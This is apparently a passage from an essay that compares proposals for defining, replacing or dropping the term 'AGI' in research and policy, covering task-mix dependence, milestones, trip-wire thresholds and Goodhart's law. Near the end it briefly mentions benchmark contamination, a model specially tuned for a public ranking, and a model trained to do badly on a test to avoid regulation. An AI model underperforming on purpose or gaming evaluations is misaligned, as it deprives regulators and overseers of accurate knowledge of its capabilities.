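Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that a claim about AGI is undefined, rather than false, until the speaker specifies the tasks, how often each kind comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. These resources include time, computing power and outside tools.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose a system scores 95% on office tasks and 40% on questions about caring for patients at home. On a test with nine office tasks for every care task, it averages 89.5%. On a test with equal numbers of each, it averages 67.5%. If the pass mark is 80%, the system counts as AGI on the first test but not on the second. Someone who is told only the result can't tell which test the speaker used.

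Majumdar's proposal is useful mainly because it makes the speaker reveal these choices. A ministry of health could then reject the first test as irrelevant to its hospitals without arguing about the nature of intelligence.

Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. How alarming this is depends on what "small" means. Replacing 1% of the tasks can't lower the average score by more than one percentage point, so only a system that barely passed would fail. Altering every task very slightly, for example by rewording the questions, could make a fragile system's score collapse. Regulators should worry much more about the second case, and they can test for it by rewording the questions themselves.

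Another of his results is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is AGI. This also applies to a system trying to certify itself, so he considers recursive self-improvement ill-posed if it relies on self-certification. Testing is still useful. No program can find every error in every other program either, but companies find many errors by testing their software. A self-improving system can also rely on tests instead of certainty, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

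The more serious objection is that somebody still has to choose the tasks. Majumdar's approach makes that choice visible but gives no reason to prefer one mix of tasks to another. A company could choose a test because its system would pass, then publish every detail of it.

### Replace it with milestones

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member who objected to loose uses of RSI, wrote in 2026 that it was time to move on from the term "AGI". She compares it to a cloud, which people can point at from far away and understand one another. The term worked that way for years because AI was so limited. Today's systems are inside the cloud. They meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so people who use the word may mean completely different things without realising it.

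She recommends naming the specific change you think will matter and explaining why. Her examples include AI that can do all of AI research, which might cause an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as people, which might cause permanent mass unemployment. She also lists AI that could do without people because it no longer needs them to supply its energy and chips, and AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration.

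Toner's best argument is that these events call for different responses and could happen years apart. Unemployment insurance would help if machines became as adaptable as workers, but not if machines no longer needed people. A government that prepared for "AGI" in general might prepare for the wrong event. Under her proposal, an official can ask which event an expert is predicting and then look for evidence of it.

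Toner's milestones need definitions too. OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about how much automation counts as recursive self-improvement, and "as adaptable as humans" is close to Chollet's definition of general intelligence and hard to measure for the same reasons. Toner also suggests using "superintelligence" for AI far beyond today's, because that stage is still distant. One reader replied that misleading definitions of the word are already appearing. The reader has a point, since the word is now in the title of a White House accord that deals mostly with auditors and company boards.

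These problems are smaller than the ones Toner is trying to solve. People who disagree about what counts as fully automated AI research are disagreeing about the same activity, and they can settle part of the dispute by observing what the remaining human researchers do.

### Stop making it the goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that researchers should stop organising their field around AGI. They describe six "traps" that they think the term makes worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. Another is "generality debt", in which researchers use a system's supposed generality as an excuse to put off deciding what it is for. They recommend replacing the single vague goal with several specific ones, and they want more people from outside the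 field to help choose them.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' strongest argument is that a team pursuing AGI can present almost any improvement as success. If a team instead sets out to detect breast cancer earlier from scans, doctors can check whether it has succeeded, and the team may have to admit that it hasn't. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also wary of tests that try to make AGI precise. They think ARC-AGI may have become another leaderboard on which companies compete, and that the winner gets a great deal of publicity.

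One objection is that companies are trying to build general systems whatever academic researchers call the goal. If researchers stopped studying AGI, the public might know less about a project that was still going ahead. Generality can also be useful in itself. The same language model can translate a letter, explain a contract and correct a program because its developers aimed for breadth. Teams with specific goals might have built a separate tool for each task. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field does need a single goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is admirable but even vaguer than AGI.

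*Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an article from the think tank Center for a New American Security, makes the equivalent argument about government. It praises the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and calls the term arbitrary and irrelevant to the main questions of national policy. Fourteen months later, the White House signed its accord on "Super Intelligence", another vague term.

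### Precise thresholds and vague words

Three of these remedies would replace a vague word with something more precise, but precise measures can fail too. Sarma and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming for it. Their main example is MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects introduced in 2020. GPT-3 scored about 43% at the time, and human experts around 90%. Three years later GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and soon so many models scored in the high 80s that their results hardly distinguished them. A law that used an MMLU score to identify the most advanced AI would have been out of date within a few years.

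High scores can also be misleading. When researchers removed one of the possible answers from MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing answer 57% of the time, so it may have seen some of the questions in training. In 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Companies would have a stronger reason to tune models for a test if the result had legal consequences. A company that wanted to avoid regulation might train its model to do badly.

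Evaluators can make their tests harder to game by keeping the questions private and replacing them often. But then the public can't check the tests, just as it can't check most of METR's evidence about Anthropic.

Sarma and colleagues are also sceptical of "trip wires", thresholds that automatically set off a policy. AI has already passed professional exams and other tests that once seemed remote, and governments didn't change course each time. Sarma and colleagues prefer to treat thresholds as prompts to review policy. Two of their examples are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Companies would have less reason to game thresholds used this way, since staying just below one wouldn't guarantee that they avoided attention. But officials could also use a review as an excuse to do nothing.

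Vague words have some advantages. Toner accepts that "justice" and "freedom" are useful even though they are fuzzy. "AGI" has helped people who disagree about almost every detail agree that much more capable AI could be dangerous and that someone should prepare for it. They might not have reached that agreement yet if they had needed a precise definition first. A narrow list of milestones could also distract people from a danger it leaves out.

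A vague standard can work in law. A driver who stays one mile an hour below the limit avoids a speeding fine, but he can still be charged with reckless driving, because a court considers everything he did. The law against reckless driving works because courts have the authority to apply it and have decided many cases. No court or regulator has comparable experience deciding whether a machine is an AGI.
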